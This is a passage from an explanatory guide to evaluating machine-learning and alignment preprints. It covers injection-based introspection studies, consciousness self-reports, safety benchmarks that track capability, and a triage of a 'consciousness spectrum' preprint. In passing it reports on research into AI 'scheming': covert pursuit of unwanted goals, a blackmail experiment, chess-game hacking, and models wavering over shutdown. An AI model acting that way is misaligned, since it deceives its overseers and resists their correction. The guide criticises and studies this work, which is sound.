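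The same model also did well on a test where a bias toward answering yes wouldn't help. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one it was. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50%. It could do both only when the injection was in the early layers, where changing an activation is similar to changing the input. The model may therefore have picked the strangest sentence, as it might if someone had inserted an odd word. Including a sentence with an odd word but no injection would test this.

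In the larger models, yes-bias explains part of the effect. Lederman and Mahowald found little of it on plain factual questions, but more on questions worded like the injection prompt. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where these rates clearly differed, it said it felt as though it had hands on 29% of trials at one injection strength, and agreed on 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so yes-bias does not explain the whole effect.

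*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* argues against the simplest form of the objection, that detection depends only on how far a vector points along a single "yes" direction. If that were true, then whenever the difference between two concept vectors, A − B, pushed the model towards yes, B − A would push it towards no. But among pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected, both vectors triggered reports in 23.3% of cases, which a single yes direction would not allow.

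### Is the model only detecting an anomaly?

A model that responds to disturbances in many directions could still be detecting only that something is unusual, not that someone altered its activations. In Lindsey's experiment, both are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials that left the model's activations alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept.

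Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original task, but they also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. When Singh and colleagues added an answer option for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen favoured "no intervention".

This is good evidence that the reports aren't specific to changes inside the model. It doesn't prove that the models lack introspection, because a system could monitor its states without knowing what caused them, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. The reports on injection trials also depend on more than the text, which is the same with and without an injection.

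The words-alone baseline for probes weakens another kind of introspection test even more. In that test, researchers compute a label from a model's activations on each sentence, show the model some labelled sentences, and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that a probe with access only to the input embeddings matched or beat the model. When they used arbitrary labels that did not follow the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label. The model therefore did not need access to its own activations to succeed on the earlier labels.

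### A document that helped Qwen and misled Llama

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues used a steering vector to inject a concept while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation, then removed the vector before asking the model about the injection. A correct answer therefore had to rely on traces left in the stored activations.

With no background information, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the researchers added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and included Lindsey's abstract, the probabilities rose to 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. Signals of the injection were visible in the middle layers even when the final answer was no, which suggests that the default prompt hid an ability the model already had.

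In Llama 3.3 70B, the same kind of document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. If H is the rate of yes answers after an injection and F is the rate without one, then

accuracy = (H + 1 − F) / 2

An accuracy of 37.9% means that H − F is −0.24, so with the document, Llama was 24 percentage points *less* likely to say yes after an injection than without one. Its answers still carried information about the injection, but anyone who believed them would have done worse than by guessing. Averaging Llama's accuracy with Qwen's 69.6% would hide this reversal.

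With a vaguer question, Qwen reached its best accuracy (84%) when meaningless filler text was added, so the document's content wasn't always what helped. Injections hardly changed answers to control questions with clear factual answers, but they shifted answers to control questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, this shift was larger than the one on the introspection question. Some of the effect may come from injections changing answers the model was already unsure about.

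### Ferrara's null result

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) reported that eight open models couldn't tell whether someone had altered their computation. The AUROC was about 0.5007 across more than 78,000 measurements.

As with the truth probes earlier, AUROC compares random pairs. Here, it is the chance that an altered trial gets a higher "something changed" score than an unaltered one, with ties counting as half. For plain yes-or-no answers, it can be worked out from H and F:

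AUROC = H(1 − F) + ½[HF + (1 − H)(1 − F)] = ½ + (H − F)/2

The first term covers pairs in which only the altered trial gets a yes, and the second covers ties. The result is the same as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' accuracy, so the formula puts the main findings on one scale:

| Model and condition | Yes after a change | Yes without one | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best setting (correct concept required) | About 20% | 0% | 0.60 |
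| Qwen3-235B, best layer | 53.9% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 0% | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 27B, weak injection | 10.8% | 0% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with the document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with the document | Not given | Not given | 0.38 |
| Ferrara's two main models, pooled | 0.14 points higher | | 0.5007 |

The figure of 0.5007 comes from 11,216 pairs of trials in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, not from all 78,000 measurements. For these two models, Ferrara could rule out an advantage of more than 0.15 percentage points of AUROC, which is a stronger result than failing to find an effect. A separate comparison of all eight models also came out at chance, but it had only 508 usable pairs.

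The information was present inside the models. A linear probe at the altered layer detected the changes with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and probes at later layers made no errors on the held-out examples. A copy of Qwen that Ferrara fine-tuned to report such changes classified all 200 test trials correctly. But the ordinary Qwen almost always reported no change, while Mistral almost always reported one. A model that always gives the same answer has an AUROC of 0.5, even if the information is present inside it.

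Qwen's stated confidence averaged 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 without one, for an AUROC of 0.647. This is only weak evidence of introspection, because the AUROC was the largest of eight estimates and general disruption could also make a model less confident.

### Why the results may not conflict

Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters, while the clearest positive results come from Claude and from open models with 27 billion or more. Ferrara mostly zeroed, rescaled, replaced or added noise to activations, whereas the other teams injected a vector for a recognisable concept. A model might detect "bread" where it doesn't belong but not detect a missing component.

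The answer format may also matter. Ferrara required replies in a fixed data format. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B but not in the much larger Qwen3-235B. The positive studies also searched for the layers and strengths that worked best, while most of Ferrara's eight-model comparison used one layer and one strength. To learn which of these differences explains the gap, researchers would need to change them one at a time, for instance by giving Ferrara's eight models Lindsey's prompt and vectors.

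Several teams have found that some large models report concept injections more often than chance, so a reader can rely on that claim for the models and prompts tested. The stronger claim, that a mechanism for monitoring internal states produces the reports, deserves a "note" until it passes a test like the one Singh and colleagues devised. In either case, a developer shouldn't treat a model's "no" as reassurance, because a model with Claude's success rate would fail to identify four out of five injections.

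### Do models claim experience, and do they represent their denials as true?

Injection studies have a known right answer, because the researchers know which trials they altered. Studies of experience don't.

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt prompted GPT, Claude and Gemini models to keep attending to their own processing. The models then tended to describe having an experience, which they rarely did after control prompts. In an open model, suppressing SAE features associated with deception and role-play made such claims more common, and amplifying those features made the claims rarer.

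Kaiser and Enderby studied the opposite behaviour in 2026. They asked open models ordinary questions about consciousness, and the models mostly denied being conscious. They then used truth probes to test whether the models' activations marked those denials as false, and found no clear evidence of this.

The two findings can both be true because they answer different questions. Berg and colleagues studied which conditions lead a model to claim experience, while Kaiser and Enderby studied whether a model's ordinary denials conflict with what it represents as true. A model could represent "I am not conscious" as true in normal conversation and still describe an experience after a prompt that resembles meditation instructions, because people who write about meditation describe experiences.

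The labels on the deception features are guesses, and suppressing role-play may change the style of an answer as well as its honesty, so the result doesn't establish that models admit to experience once they stop lying. Kaiser and Enderby's result is also limited, because truth probes often fail on kinds of statement missing from their training data, and nobody has a set of self-descriptions of experience known to be true. Even a perfect truth probe would only recover what the model treats as true, which it may have learned from texts stating that language models aren't conscious.

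### The "consciousness vector"

In July 2026, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, described a vector that made three small Llama and Gemma models claim consciousness. They built it by contrasting answers that affirmed consciousness with answers that denied it, and added it at one layer. The models then rated how far various things have minds, emotions, intentions and similar qualities, from 0 to 10:

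| What the models rated | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 2.17 | 7.04 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 |
| Technology, such as cars and televisions | 1.88 | 6.82 |
| Mountains, the ocean and other natural things | 2.26 | 6.99 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 |

Kim and colleagues chose the layer and strength partly for their effect on a separate set of self-ratings, which makes the rise in self-ratings less surprising. The rise for televisions is more informative. Before steering, the models rated humans 5.12 points above technology, and afterwards 0.29 points above it. Kim and colleagues interpret the changes as the models attributing minds more broadly, with the human rating as the exception. A vector that pushed every answer towards about 7 would produce the same table, including the exception, because the models already rated humans at about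 7.

A general tendency to agree explains much of this, but perhaps not all of it. In Gemma 2 9B, the rating for technology rose from 0.01 to 6.02 while the rating for humans fell from 7.72 to 6.84. A tendency to agree should have raised both, so a pull towards a single rating fits these results better.

The answers about the supernatural converge in the same way. The models rated whether 13 things exist, from 0 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely). Before steering, the average ratings ran from 0.84 for vampires to 1.82 for hypnotism. Adding the reported changes to those averages puts all 13 between 2.05 and 2.16, so the steered models rated vampires about as likely to exist as hypnotism.

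Some of the evidence counts against the explanation that steering simply made the models more likely to agree. Kim and colleagues also asked the models 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and steering moved their answers closer to people's. The models reported more optimism and satisfaction, even though agreeing with some of the questions would have expressed a low opinion of oneself. But the article only gives averages by topic, not separate results for those questions, and a vector that made answers generally more positive could have the same effect.

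A random-direction control would help separate these explanations, but neither the article nor its supplement reports one for steering. The study does include a placebo test in a separate part on the effects of safety training. The test kept the subjects of the questions but replaced mental qualities with physical ones, such as a robot's durability. The geometric change that Kim and colleagues found for mental qualities didn't appear (p = 0.23), which supports their claim that the change concerned minds and not robots. However, the test measured angles between directions without steering, so it can't show whether the consciousness vector would also raise a robot's rating for durability.

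Anyone with the models could find out by steering them and asking for ratings with obvious answers, such as how much seawater a television contains. They could also repeat the original questions with the random and shuffled-label controls described earlier. These checks take little computing, so the claim that this vector specifically controls self-attributed consciousness deserves a "test" from anyone who wants to use it.

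The supplement also qualifies the abstract's claim that the shifts did not impair Theory of Mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs. Steering lowered accuracy on one of the two Theory of Mind tests by 6.83 percentage points, from 40.5%, a statistically significant drop.

### When training decides the answer

Developers often train chatbots to deny being conscious, partly because claims of consciousness can mislead users. Some people conclude that self-reports are then uninformative in both directions. Bayes' rule shows why:

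odds of experience after a denial = odds before × P(denial if it has experiences) / P(denial if it has none)

If training makes the model deny experience whether or not it has any, a denial is equally probable in both cases and doesn't change the odds that the model has experiences. Removing the trained denial doesn't help, because a model that learned from the writing of people, who do have experiences, would probably then claim to have them whether or not it did.

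In Kim and colleagues' study, unsteered Llama 3 8B rated its own consciousness at 5.34 out of 10 on average, while unsteered Gemma 2 9B averaged 0.00. This gap is much more likely to come from differences in the models' training than from differences in their inner lives.

The argument is weaker for reports that researchers can check. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing a direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate for injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Training had apparently suppressed accurate reports as well as false ones. But the researchers could establish this only because they knew which trials contained an injection. If the same change made a model claim feelings more often, they could not count the false alarms.

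Binder and colleagues suggested, as a more speculative use of introspection, that a model's reports might one day inform us about states such as feelings. If researchers showed that a model accurately reports many checkable states, including kinds absent from its training, that would be a reason to take its other reports more seriously. Extending that trust to feelings would still be a larger extrapolation than using a truth probe on an unfamiliar kind of lie. For now, a reader can set aside any sentence that infers experience, or its absence, from what a model says about itself, and judge the rest of the preprint on its measurements.

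## What do alignment framing and other outward signs tell you?

Readers usually see a preprint's claim to matter for alignment in the abstract, before any evidence, along with the authors' names and employers and sometimes a prize or conference name. These signs take seconds to read, so people with little time rely on them. They can help a reader decide what to open first, but most are only weakly related to whether the result is right.

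### Why authors present results as alignment work

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) describes three ways ordinary research comes to count as safety research. Researchers may frame it that way to appeal to grantmakers. Companies may do so for public relations, especially when regulators are watching. And people tend to accept anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety work, so an author's job alone can be enough.

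The press and investors also influence what researchers write, according to *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018). Investors had sometimes funded startups on the basis of a single paper, and media coverage helped attract those investors. Workshops also affect what people write. Lipton and Steinhardt, for example, wrote their critique in response to a call for papers from an ICML workshop on debates in machine learning.

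In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues reviewed research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. Much of it had appeared in blog posts and social media threads, and the press often reported it with references to science fiction. They also write that genuine concern about AI motivates most safety researchers and may lead them to read too much into their results.

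These are mostly insiders' observations. None includes a count of how many papers changed their framing to win a grant or a job, so a reader can't use them to work out why a particular preprint mentions alignment. Knowing wouldn't help much anyway, since a result can be right or wrong whatever the author's motive.

### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put all the tests on the same scale. They then found the weighted sum of scores along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, between capability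 and each safety benchmark. In this table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.78 |
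| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safety training | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The general-ability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the first four safety benchmarks are as closely tied to capability as ordinary capability tests. Ren and colleagues found this problem in around half of the benchmarks they studied. A developer could train a bigger model and report its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

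Sometimes the choice of formula decides the result. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while another, RMS calibration error, correlated at only 0.20. For answers that are either right or wrong, the Brier score has two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

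where "accuracy" means the share of answers that are right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is 0 for each. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.05, and lower is better, so the second model appears better calibrated when it is only more accurate.

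The correlations are less precise than they look. With 26 independent models, a correlation of 0.79 would have a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.90, but many of these models are related, so the real interval is probably wider. A high correlation suggests that a property will improve as models do, so safety researchers might do more good working on something else, even if the property is important.

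Ren and colleagues left out transparency, the area closest to representation geometry, because it lacked established benchmarks. Their result still matters for any preprint that compares models. Suppose models with a cleaner "truth direction" score higher on TruthfulQA. If cleanness correlates with capability at 0.8, TruthfulQA scores correlate with capability at 0.81, and nothing else connects cleanness with TruthfulQA, then cleanness and TruthfulQA scores will correlate at roughly 0.8 × 0.81, or 0.65. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to compare models of similar capability, or change the direction within one model and check that its general accuracy stays the same.

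### Chimps, scheming and control conditions

Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They compare scheming research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers recorded such feats but didn't work out how often they would happen by chance. Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was a 16-sign repeated request for an orange.

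The comparison supports four criticisms of scheming research: it relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and attributes intentions to models too freely. In one study, models told to give wrong answers did so, as they would if they were simply following instructions. Another study counted unexpected moves as hacking a chess game, though they might just have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such experiments with a harmless story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert, mentioning that another is better, and seeing whether it wavers as much as it does over being shut down.

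A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and mostly agreed about anecdotes and controls, but said that a single violation, even without a control group, refutes a developer's claim that a model always follows its rules. The researcher also said that the paper on a well-known blackmail experiment had been open about how artificial the experiment was. In response to the criticism of language, the researcher said that a model can play a character, whose beliefs and goals people can reasonably describe. Another commenter added that strategic deception means trying to make someone believe what you don't believe yourself, so nobody can study it without referring to beliefs.

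The exception is fair, but few geometry preprints qualify for it. The claim "this model has a deception direction" needs a control, because it doesn't refute anyone's rule and almost any two sets of texts will differ along some direction. The point about beliefs also helps a reader judge the label "deception". Summerfield and colleagues say that deception requires a system to give false information while keeping an accurate representation of the truth. A probe that separates stories about liars from other stories shows neither.

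### Speculation presented as explanation

An alignment paragraph is often a guess about what a result might lead to. Guesses are useful, but Lipton and Steinhardt warn that papers often present them as explanations, which other researchers then repeat. Their example is batch normalisation, a technique that helps neural networks train. Its inventors said it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", or changes in the distribution of a network's activations during training. They never specified how to measure this shift, and later work suggested the explanation was wrong. Even so, another paper described the shift as a well-known problem.

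The paper that introduced dropout, another training technique, handled speculation better. It compared dropout to sexual reproduction at some length, but did so in a section marked "Motivation", where readers were unlikely to mistake the comparison for a finding. Lipton and Steinhardt took their bad examples from established researchers and from their own papers, so a good reputation doesn't rule out the habit.

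"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" suggests that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system working. Readers can ask the same of a sentence such as "this direction could let developers detect deception". If the authors wouldn't yet use the direction as a detector, the sentence is a proposal for future work.

### How convergence became good news for alignment

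The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is an example of a geometric claim that people have used in arguments about alignment. They reason that if all capable models converge on the same representation of reality, an AI's concepts will resemble ours. Researchers could then interpret its internals in terms of human concepts, and tools built for one model would work on others. A model that understood people well enough might even form an accurate concept of human values, which developers could use.

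One critic called this optimism premature, partly because models' agreement may only reflect how people record the world. Adding satellite images and medical scans widens the sample, but people also designed the instruments that produce them. Physics also uses different theories at different scales, and they don't always fit together smoothly, so a system that learned about every scale might not form a single set of concepts. The critic accepts that models may well converge on most subjects that matter to people, which would still be useful.

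The evidence now supports only the narrower claim that models agree about which inputs are close together, at least in broad categories. But even complete convergence wouldn't make a model safe, because a model can represent human values accurately without acting on them.

### Delete the alignment sentences

A simple test separates a preprint's alignment claim from its other results:

1. Delete every sentence about safety, alignment or control, and write the main safety claim on a separate line.
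2. For each experiment that remains, ask whether it would have come out differently if that claim were false.

If every experiment would have come out the same had the claim been false, the preprint contains no evidence for the claim, however good the experiments are. The convergence argument fails this test because vision and language models would have had the same similarity scores whether or not convergence makes AI safer. The ring of emotion words from the introduction also fails, because the plot would look the same even if the ring were useless for predicting what a model will do. But a preprint passes if it tests a lie detector on a kind of lie absent from the training data, because the detector's AUROC would probably fall towards 0.5 or below if it didn't generalise.

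The test applies a more general demand, which Morcos and Leavitt make in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, that researchers specify which results would count for and against a hypothesis. They also warn that an attractive picture can give people a false sense of understanding. One of their examples is saliency maps, the image highlights from the section on probes. The maps were meant to help people understand a classifier's decisions, and researchers can test this by asking people to predict the classifier's answers with and without them. The maps didn't help in one study and helped only slightly in another.

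A preprint that fails the deletion test may still be good science. The finding that Mistral and Llama can read weekdays from a circle doesn't depend on any use in safety. Only the alignment claim loses its support. The reader should mark that claim "set aside", or "note" if they can name an experiment that would test it.

Authors can also pass the test too easily by adding a safety benchmark that measures capability, so a reader should ask whether a general improvement in the model would have produced the same result.

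### Venue, prizes and employers

Acceptance at a conference means that a few reviewers found the written account convincing, possibly for poor reasons. Lipton and Steinhardt recall an experienced colleague advising one of them to add equations to a paper because reviewers often take them as a sign of technical depth. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular training method, included a theorem whose proof was later found to be wrong, although the method worked well. Prizes have the same weakness. Park and colleagues' polytope paper won one before it had adequate baselines.

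An author's employer is better evidence of resources than of correctness. A large laboratory can test more models and seeds, but outsiders may be unable to check its claims about its own closed models.

An author's standing is some evidence of a preprint's quality, as ICLR's lower acceptance rate for newcomers suggests, and it might reasonably affect which of two preprints a reader opens first. But checking whether the preprint includes a random baseline is a more direct test of a claim about the shape of representations.

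### Invented references

Fluent prose used to be weak evidence that an author had taken care. It is even weaker evidence now that AI can write it, so readers have started looking for signs that nobody checked the AI's work. Invented references are the easiest of these signs to verify.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against large catalogues of published work. Some genuine references never match because of odd formatting or obscure sources, so they used the failure rate from before language models were widespread as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. By August, invented references made up 0.39% of references on arXiv, the main preprint server for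 machine learning, and 1.91% on SSRN, which mostly hosts social science and law.

Most of the affected papers weren't complete fabrications. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, but the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Authors most likely accepted some of a chatbot's suggestions without looking them up. An estimated 78.8% of invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, and 85.3% of those in a sample of biology preprints were still in the journal version after peer review.

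Spot checks can miss invented references too. If 2 of a preprint's 40 references are invented, looking up five at random will find at least one only about 24% of the time. It's better to look up the references the argument depends on, which also shows whether a real source supports the claim it's cited for.

An invented reference is good evidence that nobody checked that part of the text, and a reason to check the numbers more carefully. It doesn't show that the authors measured the activations wrongly. Zhao and colleagues also found that the last authors on arXiv papers with invented references had 62% fewer earlier publications than comparable authors, so a reader who rejects every such paper will reject a lot of newcomers.

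### What the platforms now require

The Next Web reports that arXiv will ban authors for a year if they submit papers with obvious signs of unchecked AI output, such as invented references or leftover chatbot instructions. A ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", according to arXiv's scientific director, quoted in CERN Courier (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that after a ban, authors must get papers accepted elsewhere before posting them, and that first-time contributors need an endorsement from established authors. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale (*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, Times Higher Education, 2026).

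On 1 October 2026, arXiv also limited how much each person can submit. According to Avasthi (2026), the limit is two submissions a month and three active at a time, and rejected papers count towards the total. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, almost twice as many as two years earlier. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, and says that authors may still use AI as a tool. Avasthi objects that the limit ties the pace of science to the time that volunteer moderators can spare, when people working with AI can go from question to result in days. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, reports that the argument has continued.

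LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, also rejects some submissions written with language models. Some of the rejected posts contain elementary errors, such as adding quantities measured in different units.

These rules make a preprint's location a poor guide to its quality. Most invented references still get through, so a paper on arXiv may not have been checked carefully. And someone who posts elsewhere may have reached the monthly limit or not know anyone who can endorse them.

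### Breakthroughs that a chatbot believes in

Chatbots have also persuaded many people that they have made a scientific discovery when they haven't. A 2025 essay for people in this position suggests three steps. First, they should decide how much weight to give a different model's opinion, then show that model the work from a fresh account without saying whose it is. Next, they should state a specific hypothesis, register its predictions publicly and run an experiment that could prove it wrong. They should wait until after the experiment to write a short, plain account and ask researchers for feedback.

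The first step is the least reliable. When one reader tried it on a speculative draft about ageing, Gemini 2.5 Pro called the draft excellent, GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 2 out of 10 for novelty. Newer models may do better, but the disagreement is a good reason not to base a verdict on one model's assessment.

A different objection to the second step was that plenty of good science starts from observation or explains existing data without a new experiment. The essay's author largely agreed but worried that saying so would give people who had been fooled an excuse to skip the test. Requiring this step is usually reasonable for representation geometry, because anyone can download an open model and test a prediction on it. If an unknown author registers a prediction about a second model before testing it, and the prediction comes true, that is much better evidence than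 polished writing.

### Judging the work anyway

A result can be correct even if the researchers' motive was to win a grant or a chatbot wrote the abstract. AI systems now produce major results, including proofs of famous open problems in mathematics, so AI assistance no longer distinguishes weak work from strong. The 2025 essay similarly makes the point that AI involvement alone is no reason to dismiss an idea.

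Filtering by status also leaves some authors with no way to find out whether they are right. One reader of the essay wrote to experts about an AI-assisted project, got no reply, and decided to prepare it for peer review because reviewers would have to engage with it. The project may well be wrong, but the lack of replies wasn't evidence either way.

Lipton and Steinhardt accept that high standards can hold back unusual ideas, and they would rather see an idea shared than lost because it breaks their rules. They mention a breakthrough image recognition paper that combined several techniques without testing which ones mattered. Some later proved unnecessary, but the results were so important and the experiments so expensive that waiting for those tests might not have been worthwhile.

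Outward signs are therefore most useful for choosing the first check. If a preprint heavily emphasizes its importance for alignment, the reader can start with the deletion test. If the text looks machine-written, it's better to start with the key references and the code. If the paper comes from a famous laboratory, it's worth looking for the baselines first, because other readers may have assumed that someone else had already checked for them.

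## What does a full triage look like on a real preprint?

Without a time limit, a doubtful preprint can take up a whole afternoon. A workable schedule allows ten minutes for the claims and their controls, then an hour for the quickest decisive test. Replication comes last, and only if a decision depends on it.

### The procedure

In the first ten minutes, the reader looks at the abstract, the main tables and the limitations:

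1. Write each claim as one sentence, keeping shape, meaning, use and stakes apart.
2. Next to each claim, write down the control that the authors compared it with, or "none".
3. Work out roughly what the result would have been if the claim were false.
4. Ask what you would do differently if the claim were true. If the answer is nothing, give a verdict and stop.

The reader should spend the hour on a single test where the claim and the strongest competing explanation predict different results, and write down both predictions before running it.

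These times are close to those in S. Keshav's method for reading papers, which BHK Lab's *How to Read a Paper* describes as 5–10 minutes for a scan, up to an hour for a full read, and one to two hours for re-creating the work in your head. The main difference is in the second stage. You would learn more about what the authors did from another hour of reading, but you couldn't find out what shuffled labels would have scored.

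### What the filter saves

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10 of 100 preprints are sound, and the ten-minute check passes 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the others. Then 9 sound preprints and 18 unsound ones pass, so the share that is sound rises from a tenth to a third.

| Plan | Preprints that get an hour | Total hours | Sound ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour for everything | 100 | 100 | 10 |
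| Ten-minute filter, then an hour | 27 | 43.7 | 9 |
| A laxer filter that passes half of the unsound ones | 54 | 70.7 | 9 |

The filter takes 16.7 hours, so it saves time only if it removes more than a sixth of the preprints. The number of replications affects the total much more. If each takes 20 hours, replicating all 27 survivors would take 540 hours, while replicating only the two that somebody plans to use would take 40.

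The filter also loses one sound preprint in ten, which is another reason to prefer "note" to "set aside" in doubtful cases.

### A preprint about a "consciousness spectrum"

In June 2026, a preprint reported a "navigable manifold" of hypothesised consciousness-spectrum states in sentence embeddings. (A manifold is a smooth surface that can be curved and have many dimensions.) The preprint sorts short sentences into seven tiers, named Collapse, Striving, Conflict, Activation, Growth, Clarity and Unity, and scores each sentence from −5 to 5. "I feel worthless no matter what I do" scores −4.80, and "The universe breathes as God" scores 4.60.

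Four embedding models turned each sentence into a vector. The study then linked every sentence to its k nearest neighbours to make a graph. Most of the results concern paths through this graph, and the abstract makes roughly these claims:

- Sentences from the same or similar tiers lie close together.
- The top and bottom tiers form stable regions, with a "transition corridor" between them.
- Paths lead from low tiers to high ones, and this navigability is intrinsic to the embeddings.
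- The structure could help people evaluate, guide and align language models.

The study has real strengths. It used four embedding models, repeated its graph measurements with k set to 10, 15, 20 and 30, and included a control with permuted labels. It also included unguided paths to test whether the guided paths went upwards only because they were guided. The preprint calls its spectrum hypothesised and explicitly draws no conclusion about subjective experience, so dismissing it for claiming that models are conscious would be a misreading.

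### Do similar sentences lie together?

The simplest evidence is the share of links that join sentences from the same tier. These are the figures for the BGE model with ten neighbours, next to what shuffled labels would give if the seven tiers were equally large:

| Tiers joined by a link | Reported | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same tier | 54% | 14% |
| One tier apart | 23% | 24% |
| Two tiers apart | 14% | 20% |
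| More than two apart | 9% | 41% |

The tiers probably aren't exactly equal, but that couldn't explain such a large gap. The order of the tiers also shows up. Of the links that leave a tier, about half go to a neighbouring one, compared with 29% by chance. MiniLM, the weakest of the four models, shows the same pattern less clearly. (One of its rows adds up to 0.976 instead of 1. This is probably a typing error, and nothing depends on it.)

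This result is solid, but it isn't surprising. Developers train sentence encoders to place texts with similar meanings close together, so we'd expect an encoder to group sentences about despair.

### Graph distances are always longer

The preprint also compares the shortest path between two sentences through the graph with the straight-line distance between them. In BGE, the path is 2.36 times as long on average with ten neighbours and 1.82 times with thirty. A ratio above 1 might suggest a curved surface, just as the route between two cities over the Earth's surface is longer than a straight tunnel between them.

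If each link has the straight-line length between its two ends, though, the ratio can never fall below 1. The triangle inequality says that going from a to c by way of b is at least as long as going directly:

|a − c| ≤ |a − b| + |b − c|

A reader should check the code to see whether links have these lengths. If the study counted links instead, the result would still follow for most pairs. The embeddings have length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart, and a path of two or more links would count as at least 2. Only directly linked sentences could have a ratio below 1.

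The size of the ratio isn't evidence of curvature either. As we saw earlier, random unit vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly all about √2 apart, including most neighbours. Two sentences without a direct link therefore need a path of at least two steps, each about √2 long, so their ratio is about 2 or more. With thirty neighbours each and some 600 points, only about one pair in twenty has a direct link, so a structureless cloud would average roughly 2, and the reported 1.82 is no higher. The fall from 2.36 to 1.82 is also uninformative, because adding links to a graph can shorten its shortest paths but never lengthen them.

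Graph distances can be misleading even in flat space. *On the Estimation of Latent Distances Using Graph Distances* (2018) considers graphs that record only which points are neighbours. Points near the edge of a cloud have neighbours that are farther away, so paths along this "freeway" take fewer, longer steps. As a result, no single scaling factor converts the number of links into the true distances.

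A better test would compare the real ratio with one from random vectors that have the same variances and correlations. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) does this for a range of geometric measures, processing the real and random embeddings identically. One estimator of intrinsic dimension gave 61 to 71 on matched random data in 300 dimensions, so a reading far below 300 doesn't necessarily mean that the embeddings lie on a lower-dimensional surface.

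Finally, the preprint reports lower ratios within tiers than between distant tiers. This result does depend on the labels, but sentences from the same tier are more often directly linked, and directly linked sentences have a ratio of exactly 1. The result therefore adds little to the table of links.

### Do the tiers form regions?

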